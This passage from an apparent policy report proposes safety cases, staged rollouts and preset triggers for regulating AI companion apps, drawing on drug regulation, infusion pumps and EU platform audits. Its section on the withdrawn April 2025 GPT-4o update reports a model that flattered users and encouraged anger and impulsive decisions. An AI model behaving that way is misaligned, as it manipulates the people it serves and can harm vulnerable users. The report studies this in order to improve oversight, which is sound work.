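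Publicity can push the ratio up. Suppose that only 10 people had reported self-harm before a widely covered lawsuit, alongside the same 170 other complaints. The ratio would have been 1.7, too low to count as a signal. If news coverage then prompted another 20 people to report old incidents, the ratio would rise to 4.5 even though the app was no more dangerous than before. Unrelated complaints can also hide a real problem. If a price rise brought in 700 reports about billing, self-harm would fall to 30 of 900 reports, and the ratio would drop to 1.

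An investigator can check for these distortions by removing duplicates, comparing incident dates with report dates, and recalculating the ratio without the billing complaints. The regulator can then ask the provider for the conversations behind the 30 reports.

Despite its flaws, the method has a decent record with drugs. The EMA, the European Union's medicines regulator, applied it retrospectively to 191 products for which 532 side effects had been added to the official product information. The method could have flagged about 54% of the clinically important problems earlier than routine monitoring did, according to the trade publication PharmTech. It would be less reliable for companion apps at first, because there are few apps to compare and no shared database. If every app were equally harmful, every ratio would be 1 and the method would flag none of them.

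### When the argument lapses

A safety case describes a particular version of a product, and its argument no longer holds when something it depends on stops being true. OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, within days of releasing it in April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is an unusually candid account of what went wrong.

The update combined several changes that had each looked like an improvement. One trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable replies. The company believes the changes together weakened the part of training that had limited flattery. The new version flattered users and encouraged their anger and impulsive decisions.

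OpenAI's tests before release mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. None of the tests that could have blocked the release specifically measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the positive numbers, a decision it later called wrong. The user trial was poorly suited to finding sycophancy because it also relied on users' approval. A companion app provider that monitors only ratings and time spent may record the same kind of failure as a success.

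The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. That was a fast response, but ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Even the much smaller example app would have about 860 crisis conversations in four days.

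A staged rollout to a tenth of users would expose fewer people to the new version, which would handle about 150 crisis conversations a week. That is enough to detect a rise in bad replies from 1% to 10%, which takes about 100 conversations in each group. Detecting a rise from 1% to 2% takes about 2,300 in each group, or roughly three weeks with all users split evenly between the old and new versions. Monitoring is therefore useful mainly for catching large failures, and the provider still has to repeat its crisis tests before each release. Outside groups can also repeat tests, as the Youth AI Safety Institute did when it ran the same prompts on ChatGPT before and after the launch of the teenage version and found that some protections had become worse.

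After a change to the product, the provider needs to replace only the evidence that the change could affect, so the safety case should list which evidence depends on which part of the product. For example, new software for checking faces leaves the crisis tests valid, and a new outfit for the character probably affects no evidence. A substantial modification is an update that materially changes what the product does, so that earlier evidence may no longer apply (California law has its own definition). A new underlying model is the obvious example, but the GPT-4o case is a reason to count any change to training, memory or the system prompt as well.

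A safety argument can also stop being valid when the app has not changed. Teenagers may suddenly start using it, users may share a way around its safeguards, or a new study may show that a supposedly harmless feature increases dependence. The three-month limit on the example app's main claim forces a review even if nobody notices such a development.

### Triggers set in advance

People find reasons to delay action when a popular product looks dangerous. After a study linked heavy ChatGPT use to worse outcomes, safety researchers at OpenAI proposed nudging people in very long sessions to take a break. They were unsure how hard to press the product team, and some colleagues thought the study was too small and badly designed. The idea stalled until reports of severe effects emerged months later, according to an article on the MIT Media Lab's website. The doubts about the study may have been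 reasonable, but nobody had agreed beforehand how much evidence would justify such a minor precaution.

The example app's provider could commit to these triggers before release:

| What happens | What the provider must do |
|---|---|
| Clinicians find eight or more bad replies in the weekly sample of 300 crisis conversations | Revert the latest update within a day and repeat the crisis tests |
| Reviewers confirm that a reply encouraged suicide or supplied a method | Pause the character or feature that day until they find the cause |
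| A family, clinician or lawsuit links a death or serious injury to the app | Preserve the conversations and tell the regulator within three days |
| The app misses more than half of the planted accounts that claim to be under 18 | Pause sexual role play for everyone who has not given strong proof of age |
| The supplier changes the underlying model | Treat the old crisis tests as void and repeat them before using the new model |

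The threshold of eight assumes that the safety case allows bad replies in 1% of crisis conversations, or an average of three in a sample of 300. At that rate, chance alone would produce eight or more about once every year and a half. A threshold of five would raise a false alarm about every five weeks, and staff would soon learn to ignore it. If the true rate rose to 4%, the threshold of eight would be reached in about nine weeks out of ten. It would catch a rise to 2% in only about one week in four, so the provider should add a slower trigger. A trigger set at twenty bad replies in four weeks would catch that rise about 80% of the time.

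The person who decides whether a trigger has been met should not be responsible for the app's growth. The provider should tell the regulator if it changes a threshold, and should keep the previous version ready to restore. Reverting an update can also upset users, so the provider should pause a single feature instead when that is enough, and tell users what has changed before they next open the app.

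## Compelled explanations in medicine

A company cannot sell a new prescription drug in the United States until it persuades the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the drug's benefits outweigh its risks. It does this mainly with controlled trials, in which some patients take the drug and others take a placebo or an older treatment.

Trials before approval are too small to reveal every danger. When FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in May 1999, the safety data covered about 5,000 patients who had taken it and showed no increase in heart attacks or strokes, according to FDA's *Vioxx (rofecoxib) Questions and Answers* (2004). By the 3/*n* rule, a side effect that affects one patient in 1,700 has a 5% chance of not appearing at all among 5,000. An increase in a common event such as a heart attack is harder to detect, because some patients would have had one without the drug.

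The maker's duties therefore continue after approval. It must pass reports of suspected side effects to regulators, who search them for signs of safety problems, and keep the drug's label (the official information for doctors) up to date. For some drugs, the FDA also requires a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS), a safety programme that the maker must run to sell the drug. Congress created this power in 2007 after widely reported cases of approved drugs causing deaths, as *Patient and Caregiver Experiences With and Perceptions of Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy Programs* reports.

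The lightest REMS consists of a leaflet for patients and a plan for informing doctors. A stricter one may require training for prescribers, a register of patients, or proof of a blood test before the pharmacy dispenses the drug. In May 2023, 59 of the 63 programmes in force had such requirements, according to *Physician experiences with and perceptions of risk evaluation and mitigation strategy programs*. FDA had been reducing the number of programmes for years. *Don't sell out safety*, an article defending the programmes, reports that in 2011 the agency began releasing 145 less dangerous drugs from their requirements, out of 222 programmes.

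In 2013, the inspector general of the US health department questioned whether the FDA had enough evidence to tell if these programmes were meeting their goals. A company could hold every training session and file every report on time without anyone knowing whether fewer patients were harmed.

### Vioxx

Merck, which made Vioxx, compared it with an older painkiller, naproxen, in a trial called VIGOR. The 8,076 participants had rheumatoid arthritis, and the trial's main purpose was to find out which drug was gentler on the stomach, according to *Cardiovascular Risk of Nonsteroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs*. Vioxx was gentler, but its users had more heart attacks. The medical journal that published the trial in November 2000 later learned that the article had left out three of them. Its editors, Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen (2005), in *Expression of Concern*, compared the results with and without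 the missing cases:

| Data | Heart attacks, Vioxx | Heart attacks, naproxen | Ratio of risks | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the three cases | 17 | 4 | 4.25 | 1.39 to 17.37 |
| With the three cases | 20 | 4 | 5.00 | 1.68 to 20.13 |

In the complete data, each group had about 2,700 person-years of use, so Vioxx users had roughly six more heart attacks per 1,000 people a year than naproxen users.

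Merck's explanation was that naproxen had protected the heart and Vioxx merely lacked this benefit. The published article presented the result as a lower risk with naproxen. This explanation had some basis, because naproxen hinders blood clotting, as aspirin does. But to explain the whole difference, naproxen would have had to prevent 80% of heart attacks, far more than aspirin prevents. VIGOR could not settle the question because it had no placebo group.

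Merck's explanation, that naproxen was protective, was an untested defeater for the claim that Vioxx caused heart attacks. In September 2001, FDA sent Merck a warning letter about its advertising, stating that "no adequate and well-controlled studies" supported the theory, according to California Healthline's *FDA Warns Merck about 'Misleading' Arthritis Drug Ads*. Janet Woodcock, a senior FDA official, later said in a PBS interview, *FDA's Dr. Janet Woodcock*, that Merck really believed its explanation and that FDA stayed sceptical until it had definitive data. Doctors kept prescribing Vioxx while FDA waited for that data.

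The editors first learned of the three omitted heart attacks in 2001, when FDA made updated data public, and believed the authors had not known in time to include them. In 2005, a memo obtained in the Vioxx lawsuits showed that at least two of the authors had known of the heart attacks four and a half months before publication. The editors also found that someone had deleted other data on heart problems from the manuscript two days before it was submitted. Merck replied that the three heart attacks happened after a cut-off date set in advance, according to CMAJ, the Canadian Medical Association's journal. ABC News' *Doctors Upset Over Latest Vioxx Revelation* reports that Merck also said it had disclosed them to FDA in 2000.

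A cut-off date is a poor reason to leave known heart attacks out of an article about safety, though it is a sensible precaution against a company stopping the count at a convenient moment. Omitting the three cases had little effect on the overall ratio, but it lowered the ratio among patients with no medical reason to take aspirin from 3.00 to 2.25. According to the editors, the incomplete data led to a misleading conclusion that the danger differed between these patients and those who needed aspirin. A company can give its regulator a full account and still leave the people who use its product misinformed. If Merck's account is right, the regulator had the full count, while doctors who relied on the journal did not.

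The FDA received the VIGOR results in June 2000 and discussed them with its advisers in February 2001. The label did not mention them until April 2002, after what Woodcock described as a negotiation with Merck. The decisive evidence came from APPROVe, a trial of whether Vioxx prevented colon polyps. It compared Vioxx with a placebo, so a protective rival drug could not explain the result. *A review of the benefits and risks of nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drugs* reports that the trial had 2,586 participants, with 46 heart attacks, strokes and similar events among those on Vioxx and 26 among those on the placebo. An independent board had been monitoring the data, and the trial ended early.

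Merck withdrew Vioxx worldwide on 30 September 2004, more than four years after FDA received the VIGOR results. FDA said it had not required the withdrawal.

The provider of a companion app could easily be in Merck's position. Suppose a trial compares two versions of the example app, and people who use the warmer character end up lonelier than people who use the neutral one. The provider could argue that the neutral character relieves loneliness and the warm one does no harm. To test that explanation, it would need a third group with no app. The provider should include that group from the start, or at least treat the warm character as harmful until it has tested the more favorable explanation.

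### Opioids

The FDA took two very different approaches to opioid painkillers. Its programme for long-acting opioids, which release the drug over many hours and often contain more of it per dose, relied on educating prescribers and counselling patients, according to *Abuse and Diversion of Immediate Release Opioid Analgesics*. The agency hoped that better-informed doctors would prescribe more carefully and fewer people would become addicted or overdose.

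A maker can count how many doctors finish a course and test what they remember, but it is much harder to show that the course prevented an overdose. The programme applied across the country, so there was no similar group of untrained doctors for comparison. Opioid prescribing was also changing for other reasons. It peaked in 2012 and then fell slightly, so a maker could credit the training with a decline that would have happened anyway.

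The programme's narrow scope made any effect even harder to see. Long-acting products were only about 10% of the American opioid market. If they caused 20% of overdoses and the training prevented a tenth of those, total overdoses would fall by 2%, too little to distinguish from ordinary year-to-year variation. Published evidence on the stricter REMS programmes in general is mixed, but for this one the data could hardly have shown whether it worked.

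The programme for fast-acting fentanyl was much stricter. These products deliver a powerful opioid through the lining of the mouth to treat sudden bursts of pain in cancer patients who already tolerate opioids. The same dose can stop the breathing of someone who has no tolerance. FDA therefore required restricted distribution. A clear test of the programme was whether the right patients were getting the drug.

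*Association of a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy Program With Transmucosal Fentanyl Prescribing* used records from Medicare, the public insurance that mainly covers older Americans, to compare prescribing trends before and after the mitigation programme began. Total prescribing fell only temporarily, but the share that went to patients without known tolerance fell and stayed lower.

This is reasonable evidence that the restrictions improved prescribing, though another change at the same time could explain the improvement. The study measured who received the drug rather than who died from it. But that is close to the harm, and the data came from an insurer's records, which the makers did not control. For a companion app, the nearest equivalent of the long-acting opioid programme would be a safety tutorial for new users. If a provider reported that 95% of new users had completed it,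 a regulator would learn almost nothing about whether they were safer.

### Isotretinoin and thalidomide

Some drugs are dangerous mainly to an unborn child, so it is possible to check for the danger each time before supplying them. Thalidomide, a sedative first sold in the 1950s, had harmed some 10,000 children by the time Germany and several other countries took it off the market in 1961 and 1962, according to *Epidemiological Surveillance of Birth Defects Compatible with Thalidomide Embryopathy in Brazil*. Many had severely shortened limbs. Doctors noticed quickly because so many babies were suddenly born with a rare and distinctive defect.

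Most harms are harder to recognise. A heart attack caused by Vioxx looks like any other heart attack, and a suicide that a chatbot encouraged may look like any other suicide. Clinicians are unlikely to notice a rise in either just by staying alert.

Thalidomide later returned as a treatment for other diseases, including multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. In the United States, every patient must enrol in a safety programme. Women who could become pregnant must have a negative pregnancy test before treatment, use two forms of contraception and take another test every four weeks, according to *Potential Use of Thalidomide in Glioblastoma Treatment*. Brazil, by contrast, approved thalidomide for a complication of leprosy in 1965 but did not publish detailed controls until decades later, according to *The organization, weaknesses, and challenges of the control of thalidomide in Brazil*.

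There are better figures for isotretinoin, an effective drug for severe acne that can also cause grave birth defects. An earlier American programme, called SMART, required pregnancy tests, but more than a third of women did not receive the ones they were supposed to have before treatment, according to *What Is the Best Approach to Reducing Birth Defects Associated with Isotretinoin?*. Its replacement, iPLEDGE, began in 2006 and tied the tests to the supply of the drug. *Differences in isotretinoin start, interruption, and early termination across race and sex* describes the procedure:

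1. The patient, doctor, pharmacist and supplier all register in one database.
2. A woman who could become pregnant uses two forms of contraception, starting at least a month before treatment and ending a month after it.
3. Every month, her doctor confirms in the database that she has had counselling, is using contraception and has a negative pregnancy test.
4. She confirms her contraception within the same seven-day window, and only then can the pharmacy supply the drug.

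More than 4,600 pregnancies were nevertheless reported between 2006 and 2017, according to *Compliance with the European Pregnancy Prevention Programme in Isotretinoin Treatment*. The rate was highest in the first year, at 0.65%, and then stayed between 0.3% and 0.5% a year. This is far below the rate among all American women of childbearing age, of whom very roughly one in ten becomes pregnant each year. But iPLEDGE may not have caused the difference, because doctors would have warned these patients about birth defects anyway.

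Canada is a useful comparison because its programme is voluntary. It asks for written consent, two negative tests before treatment and two forms of contraception but, unlike iPLEDGE, does not make supply of the drug depend on them. *Using Natural Language Processing to Examine the Uptake, Content, and Readability* recounts that among 59,271 Canadian patients there were between 3.1 and 6.2 pregnancies per 1,000 users during treatment. The American rate of 0.3% to 0.5% is 3 to 5 per 1,000. The figures are not strictly comparable, since the American rate is yearly and the Canadian one covers courses of treatment. Still, if the monthly gate had a very large effect, one would expect a clearer gap.

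The rate in the Canadian study also depended heavily on the method of counting. It rose to 24.9 per 1,000 when the researchers followed patients for long enough to include a full pregnancy, though some of those pregnancies may have begun after treatment ended. A company that chose its own definition could report a rate several times lower than an outsider would find.

Reviews disagree about whether iPLEDGE improved on SMART. *Compliance with the European Pregnancy Prevention Programme in Isotretinoin Treatment* reports that iPLEDGE does not appear to have reduced exposed pregnancies significantly. *Isotretinoin; A review on the Utilization Pattern in Pregnancy* reports a significant reduction in a comparison at the health provider Kaiser Permanente. That comparison had only 29 exposed pregnancies in 9,912 courses of treatment. If half the courses fell under each programme, a statistically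 significant reduction would have required a split of about 21 to 8, a fall of about 60%. A smaller but worthwhile improvement would probably have gone undetected.

There is also reason to expect only a modest effect. Under SMART, an estimated 13% of exposed pregnancies had begun before treatment, so a perfect test at the start would have prevented about one exposure in eight. The others began later, for example through failed attempts at abstinence or inconsistent contraception. A monthly test can shorten these exposures but cannot prevent the pregnancies. The same limit applies to a companion app that screens for suicidal thoughts at sign-up, because many of the users at risk will become suicidal later.

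iPLEDGE can therefore take credit for closing an obvious gap in testing and for making exposed pregnancies easier to count. The evidence that it prevented many more of them than a good voluntary programme would have is weak.

### Clozapine

Strict programmes can also harm patients by keeping them from a drug they need. Clozapine treats severe schizophrenia in people whom other drugs have not helped, and FDA has also approved it for certain patients at risk of repeated suicidal behaviour. It can cause severe neutropenia, a dangerous shortage of the white blood cells that fight infection. Its REMS required prescribers, pharmacies and patients to enrol, and prescribers had to report blood counts before a pharmacy could supply the drug.

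FDA (2025) ended the programme on 13 June 2025. Its advisers had voted 14 to 1 for this the previous November, according to Psychiatric News' *FDA Announces Elimination of Clozapine REMS* (2025). FDA had examined whether the risk had changed since it approved the drug in 1989, whether doctors now understood the risk better, and how far they actually monitored patients' blood. The evidence covered 20 years and included studies with a Boston hospital, the health service for military veterans and FDA's own monitoring system.

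The drug was as dangerous as before. FDA still recommends regular blood tests, and the risk is highest in the first 18 weeks. But FDA concluded that doctors now knew about the danger, and that the label and a new patient leaflet were enough. Patients and caregivers had testified that the programme sometimes made the drug hard to get. For someone with severe schizophrenia, a missing form could interrupt a treatment that has no substitute.

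The programme may have helped to make blood tests routine, so FDA's decision does not prove that it was useless. The decision is a good example of how to retire a safeguard because FDA asked what the safeguard added to current practice, used records from several independent sources and weighed the burden on patients.

A provider should apply the same test to its own restrictions. An app that locked out everyone who mentioned suicide would have no bad crisis replies on record, because it would have no crisis conversations, but some of the people it locked out might have had nobody else to talk to.

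### Safety cases for infusion pumps

FDA has also tried using actual safety cases, for infusion pumps, which deliver drugs or fluids into a patient's body at a set rate. Between 2005 and 2009 it received about 56,000 reports of adverse events involving the pumps, some of them fatal, and manufacturers carried out 87 recalls, according to FDA's *White Paper Infusion Pump Improvement Initiative*. Many of the problems came from software errors, confusing controls or other design faults that the manufacturers could have corrected.

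In 2010 FDA proposed that makers submit a safety case with each new infusion pump. The head of the branch that reviewed pumps at CDRH, FDA's centre for medical devices, said the early cases were inadequate (Medtech Insight, *Early Infusion Pump "Assurance" Cases Inadequate, CDRH Branch Chief Says*, August 2010). The branch chief also said that preparing safety cases was slowing down applications (The Gray Sheet, *Assurance Cases Are Slowing Down Infusion Pump Submissions, Branch Chief Says*).

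In its final guidance, from December 2014, FDA asks for claims, arguments and evidence, much as in the hotline example. The maker must identify the patients and conditions the pump is for, and show that it has dealt with the causes of four broad hazards: delivery errors, the wrong treatment, contamination and physical injury. FDA also recommends a separate argument, often called a confidence case, that the list of hazards is complete. Its reviewers then check the arguments against data from pumps already on the market. The guidance is a recommendation, and makers may use another approach that satisfies the law.

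Several of its details would suit a companion app. Makers should consider predictable misuse. One listed hazard is a warning that appears so often that users ignore it, which could easily happen with a hotline message. The FDA also expects most modified pumps to need a new application, because most changes could significantly affect safety.

Commenters disputed the cost from the start. FDA's *Safety Assurance Case* (2014) estimates that each case takes 112 hours of work, or $7,280. One commenter estimated 560 hours for an experienced team, at 10 hours for each of 56 hazards. Another surveyed manufacturers and found an average of nearly 13 months of one person's work. FDA kept its estimate, partly because it did not count analysis that the law already required. The estimates therefore differ partly because they count different work, but a small company has to pay for all of it.

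FDA tried the method on 30 applications between April 2010 and August 2012. According to FDA's *Infusion Pump Improvement Initiative*, more pumps gained clearance and fewer makers withdrew their applications. Makers took longer to answer FDA's questions, while FDA's own review time did not change significantly. These results suggest that safety cases helped makers and reviewers resolve problems, but they do not show that the pumps injured fewer patients.

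FDA's later figures cannot fill this gap. FDA's *TPLC*, a database of medical devices, lists 90 recalls of general infusion pumps posted between February 2021 and March 2026, and 46 of them were in Class I, the most serious category. That resembles the 87 recalls of 2005 to 2009, but the older figure may cover more types of pump, and nobody can calculate a rate without knowing how many pumps were in use. The number of adverse-event reports is even less informative:

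| Year | Reports on general infusion pumps |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 199,342 |
| 2022 | 888,020 |
| 2023 | 165,838 |
| 2024 | 57,730 |
| 2025 | 53,488 |

About half of the reports since 2021 mention a crack, so a single widespread defect, or a change in how one company reported it, could explain much of the 2022 rise in reports. Pumps are unlikely to have become four times as dangerous that year and then sixteen times safer.

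The FDA treats safety cases as confidential, like the rest of a maker's application, and in 2014 it said it did not intend to publish or tabulate the results. Outside researchers therefore cannot compare the arguments in a safety case with the recalls that followed. A regulator of companion apps should plan that comparison before it asks for the first safety case. It could, for example, require safety cases from a randomly chosen half of providers a year earlier than from the rest, and publish the rate of harmful replies in both groups.

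### What the better programmes had in common

The drug programmes differed in what anyone could learn from them:

| Programme | What someone could count | Check before supply | Data the maker did not control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vioxx, before withdrawal | Heart attacks in trials | Ordinary prescription | Little, since Merck ran the decisive trials |
| Long-acting opioids | Mainly training and knowledge | Ordinary prescription | Overdose figures with many other causes |
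| Fast-acting fentanyl | Prescriptions to patients without tolerance | Restricted distribution | Medicare records |
| Isotretinoin | Pregnancies during treatment | Monthly pregnancy test | Health providers' records |
| Clozapine | Blood counts and neutropenia | Reported blood count | Hospital and veterans' records |

A measurable harm and independent data made the most difference. With both, researchers could detect an improvement in fentanyl prescribing, and FDA could decide that clozapine no longer needed its programme. Vioxx's harm was measurable, but Merck controlled most of the evidence and interpreted it in its own favour. The opioid training programme had no measure that could separate its effect from other influences.

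The case for a gate on each use is more mixed. A gate makes a safeguard hard to skip, and the missed tests under SMART show why that matters. It also records each use, which helps with counting. But a gate works only if the check detects the danger, and it can keep out people who need the product. A companion app could require strong proof of age before each session of sexual role play because age can be verified, but no comparable test can predict whether the next conversation will make a lonely person more dependent.

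The power to withdraw a product gives the maker a reason to take the other requirements seriously, but Vioxx shows how little that power achieves if nobody has decided when to use it. FDA could legally withdraw its approval, had seen a fivefold difference in heart attacks, and had rejected the company's explanation as unproven. Even so, the results took 22 months to reach the label, and Merck eventually made the decision to withdraw the drug. Triggers set in advance, like those proposed for the example app, would have forced an earlier choice. For example, Merck might have had to stop selling the drug for long-term use unless, within six months, it began a trial designed to measure heart attacks.

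### A drug does not change

Every Vioxx tablet contained the same molecule, so a heart attack in 2000 was evidence about the tablets on sale in 2004. Evidence about a chatbot goes out of date much faster. The example app's main claim is valid for only three months, so it would have expired 17 times between FDA's receipt of the VIGOR results and the withdrawal of Vioxx. A regulator that waited four years for a definitive trial of a chatbot would get results for a product that no longer existed.

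Infusion pumps are a closer match because they run on software, but a provider that updates its chatbot every week cannot wait for clearance before each change, as a pump maker can before selling a modified model. Long delays might also hold back urgent safety fixes. The regulator could instead approve the provider's procedure for making changes, including the tests each update must pass and the results that would force the provider to reverse an update.

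Medicine also divides responsibility among several parties. The maker supplies the drug, a doctor prescribes it, and a pharmacist can refuse to dispense it. Insurers and hospitals keep their own records of what happens next. The provider of a companion app usually controls the product, who can use it, and the conversation records, so nobody outside the company automatically gets the kind of data that exposed the problems with fentanyl prescribing. A law would have to give outsiders access, for instance by letting approved researchers draw their own random samples of crisis conversations under strict privacy rules.

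In other respects a provider has an easier task than a drug maker. It can check every message at little cost, while iPLEDGE requires a monthly laboratory test. It can also stage a rollout and reverse it overnight, whereas no drug maker can recall pills from pharmacies that quickly.

Weighing benefits against risks is the hardest part of the drug model to transfer to companion chatbots. The FDA can accept clozapine's dangers because trials have shown that the drug helps people with severe schizophrenia. A provider that does not offer its app as therapy never has to show that the app helps anyone, so a regulator has no proven benefit to weigh against the harm.

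## Compelled explanations from online platforms

An online platform, unlike a drug, can launch in the European Union without anyone's approval. But the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest platforms and search engines to explain every year what harm their services might do and how they are reducing it. This rule applies to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, such as Facebook, TikTok and Google Search. The risks they must assess include harm to minors and to users' physical and mental well-being, which are also the main concerns about companion apps.

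### The yearly cycle

1. The platform assesses its "systemic risks", which arise from its design, the way it works or the way people use it. It must also do this before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks.
2. It takes measures to reduce the risks. These must be reasonable, proportionate and effective.
3. It hires and pays an independent auditor, whose opinion can be positive, positive with comments, or negative. Unless the opinion is positive, the auditor must recommend specific changes.
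4. It publishes the assessment, the audit and its response to the recommendations.
5. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can demand more information, investigate, and fine the platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

*Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023) reproduces a provision that also requires the platform to keep its supporting documents for at least three years and hand them over on request. Approved researchers can request non-public data, which gives outsiders some of the access they lack with companion apps.

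The main thing the Digital Services Act lacks, compared with a safety case, is a stated level of acceptable harm. It neither sets one nor requires the platform to choose one. A platform can therefore complete the whole compliance cycle without making a claim that evidence could contradict.

### What the published assessments contain

The public first saw these reports in November 2024. *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026) points out that almost every company used its own method because there was no official one. According to KPMG, one of the audit firms, some platforms left out their estimates of each harm's likelihood and severity. Readers of those reports could not tell how large a risk was before the platform acted or how much remained afterwards. According to Deloitte's *Internet Regulation Updater*, auditors are supposed to examine how the platform analysed its risks before and after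 its measures, but nobody seems to have counted how many reports state the residual risk.

*From First to Second Iteration* (2026), by the European civil society groups Liberties and EPD, examined the second round of reports from seven services, including Facebook, YouTube and TikTok. The reports listed many measures against threats to elections and public debate, but gave no baseline figures, measurable outcomes or comparison with what would have happened otherwise. Without these, nobody outside the company can tell whether a measure worked.

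Reviews of other subjects found similar gaps. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law compared three years of reports from five platforms, concentrating on fundamental rights. The reports often ran to more than 100 pages, but some of their figures were irrelevant and many of their claims lacked evidence, according to EDRi's *Five lessons from three years of risk assessments* (2026). CERRE's *Evaluating systemic risk management under the DSA* looked for specific targets on terrorist content and found intentions and definitions instead. None of these reviews concentrated on mental health, but the same weakness appeared in three unrelated subjects, so it is probably general.

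Readers may learn little from even a precise number. TikTok reported labelling 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year, about 70% of them automatically. Scott and Jahangir (2026) note in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that it was unclear whether this was all the synthetic content on the platform. If the labelled videos were only half of it, TikTok missed as many as it labelled.

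The example app could report an equally impressive figure, since its detector's 11,335 weekly flags would add up to almost 590,000 hotline messages a year. Most of those messages would be shown to people who were not in crisis. A regulator should instead ask how much each safeguard reduced the rate of bad replies, which a staged rollout could often measure.

### What auditors would not certify

Three large accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the first 19 audits. Albert (2025) read all 19 for *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* and found that, on the duties to assess and reduce risk, the auditors mostly checked procedures. They looked at whether the platform had a documented process and had matched each risk to a measure. Most of their opinions on these duties were positive.

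The auditors of four platforms (AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok) declined to give an opinion on these duties because the Commission was already investigating. The audit firms' industry group had advised this because the Commission might hold evidence the auditor had not seen. Holznagel (2025) reports in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* that EY declined to give an opinion on 14 provisions in its audit of Facebook, including the one on protecting minors. He argues that the DSA contains no such exemption, and that an audit is especially useful where regulators already suspect a breach. His argument is persuasive, because an auditor can always state what evidence it saw and let the Commission weigh it.

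EY also gave no opinion on the design, operation or monitoring of the platforms' algorithms. Its contract with Facebook's owner, Meta, left interpreting the law to Meta, so where the DSA requires a "timely" response to a complaint, the audit used Facebook's own definition of 72 hours. A companion app's auditor could likewise accept the provider's definition of a bad reply and decline to assess the chatbot.

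These limits come partly from the method. The firms used a general assurance standard derived from financial auditing, under which auditors inspect documents, interview managers and observe procedures at a single point in time. That suits an accounting system, which will probably work the same way tomorrow. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) examined audits of four platforms and found inconsistent methods and little technical depth. It recommends creating simulated users and recording what the algorithm shows them. MIRROR-Eval did much the same with companion apps, so a chatbot audit could include such tests from the start.

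Audit opinions improved in the second year, according to KPMG figures in Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*:

| Opinion on an obligation | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

Some of this is probably real progress, but the shares add up to 100% in both years, so they apparently leave out obligations on which the auditor gave no opinion. A platform could improve the average by hiring an auditor who gives fewer opinions. X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, had been the only firm to give negative opinions on the duties to assess and reduce risk. X declined to follow FTI's recommendations on those duties and replaced it in the second year with BDO, which gave no opinion where the Commission was investigating.

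Even a critical auditor cannot force a platform to change. In 2026, Pornhub again refused to check ages across its whole site, arguing that users would move to less safe sites and that checks would threaten adults' privacy. Its auditor, FTI, rejected this reasoning and rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row.

For companion apps, a regulator could assign the auditor, charge the provider for the work, and require an opinion on every obligation. The auditor would still depend on fees, but the provider could not replace a critical firm with a more cautious one.

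### TikTok Lite

In April 2024, TikTok released a slimmed-down app called TikTok Lite in France and Spain. Adult users earned points for watching videos, liking posts and inviting friends, and could exchange the points for rewards such as Amazon vouchers. TikTok launched this reward scheme without first assessing its risks, although paying people to keep watching could obviously encourage compulsive use.

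The Commission gave TikTok 24 hours to submit a risk assessment. When TikTok missed the deadline, the Commission opened formal proceedings on 22 April and threatened to suspend the scheme. TikTok paused the scheme two days later and in August made a legally binding commitment to withdraw it from the EU permanently. The case took 105 days and ended without a fine.

The case moved quickly because the Commission could easily prove that a document was missing and did not have to show that the scheme had made anyone dependent. The threat to stop the feature also mattered more than a distant fine would have. But TikTok gave up little, since the scheme was new and not central to its business. The Commission has also challenged infinite scroll and autoplay, which are central to TikTok's business, and that case had reached only preliminary findings by September 2026, according to Sarah K (2026), in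 *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement*, an article for the Center for Countering Digital Hate.

The DSA lets platforms decide which new features are likely to have a "critical impact" and so need an assessment before launch. According to Albert, at least three of the first audits recommended clearer internal policies on this point, but none identified a feature that the platform should have assessed. A rule for companion apps should list the features that always need an assessment, such as long-term memory, romantic role play and rewards for daily use.

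### Facebook's research on teenagers

Facebook's researchers spent several years studying Instagram's effects on teenagers' mental health before the public learned of the research. In September 2021 the Wall Street Journal published findings from documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, had copied. One slide from 2019 stated that Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. Another reported that teenagers blamed Instagram for increases in anxiety and depression.

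In public, the company was more reassuring. In March 2021 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told Congress that research he had seen suggested that using social apps to connect with others could benefit mental health. In August two senators asked the company for its internal findings on young people, and it replied without providing them.

After the leak, Facebook objected that the newspaper had misrepresented the research. It said that some of the research drew on only 40 teenagers, and that the one-in-three figure applied to girls who already had body image issues. It added that on 11 of 12 problems, more of the girls who struggled with them thought Instagram had helped than thought it had made things worse.

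Some of these objections are sound. Teenagers' opinions about what harmed them are weak evidence of cause, for the same reason that surveys of lonely chatbot users are. But the company could have published the studies with those objections. Instead, outsiders saw the evidence only because an employee leaked it. Zuckerberg's statement to Congress may have been accurate about the research he had in mind, but it omitted the findings that pointed the other way.

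Facebook had no general duty at the time to publish such research, so Haugen complained to the American securities regulator that the company had misled investors. Under the DSA, the Commission can now demand a platform's internal studies, though it has to know what to ask for. A companion app provider should therefore have to list every study of its users' well-being when the study begins, and report the result whether or not it is favourable. Otherwise the provider could cite only the reassuring studies in its safety case.

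### X and the Australian notice

Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, uses a narrower method. It can send a company a legal notice with specific questions and publish a summary of the answers. In February 2023 it asked Twitter (now X) and four other companies how they dealt with child sexual abuse material, including how quickly they responded to reports and which tools they used to find the material.

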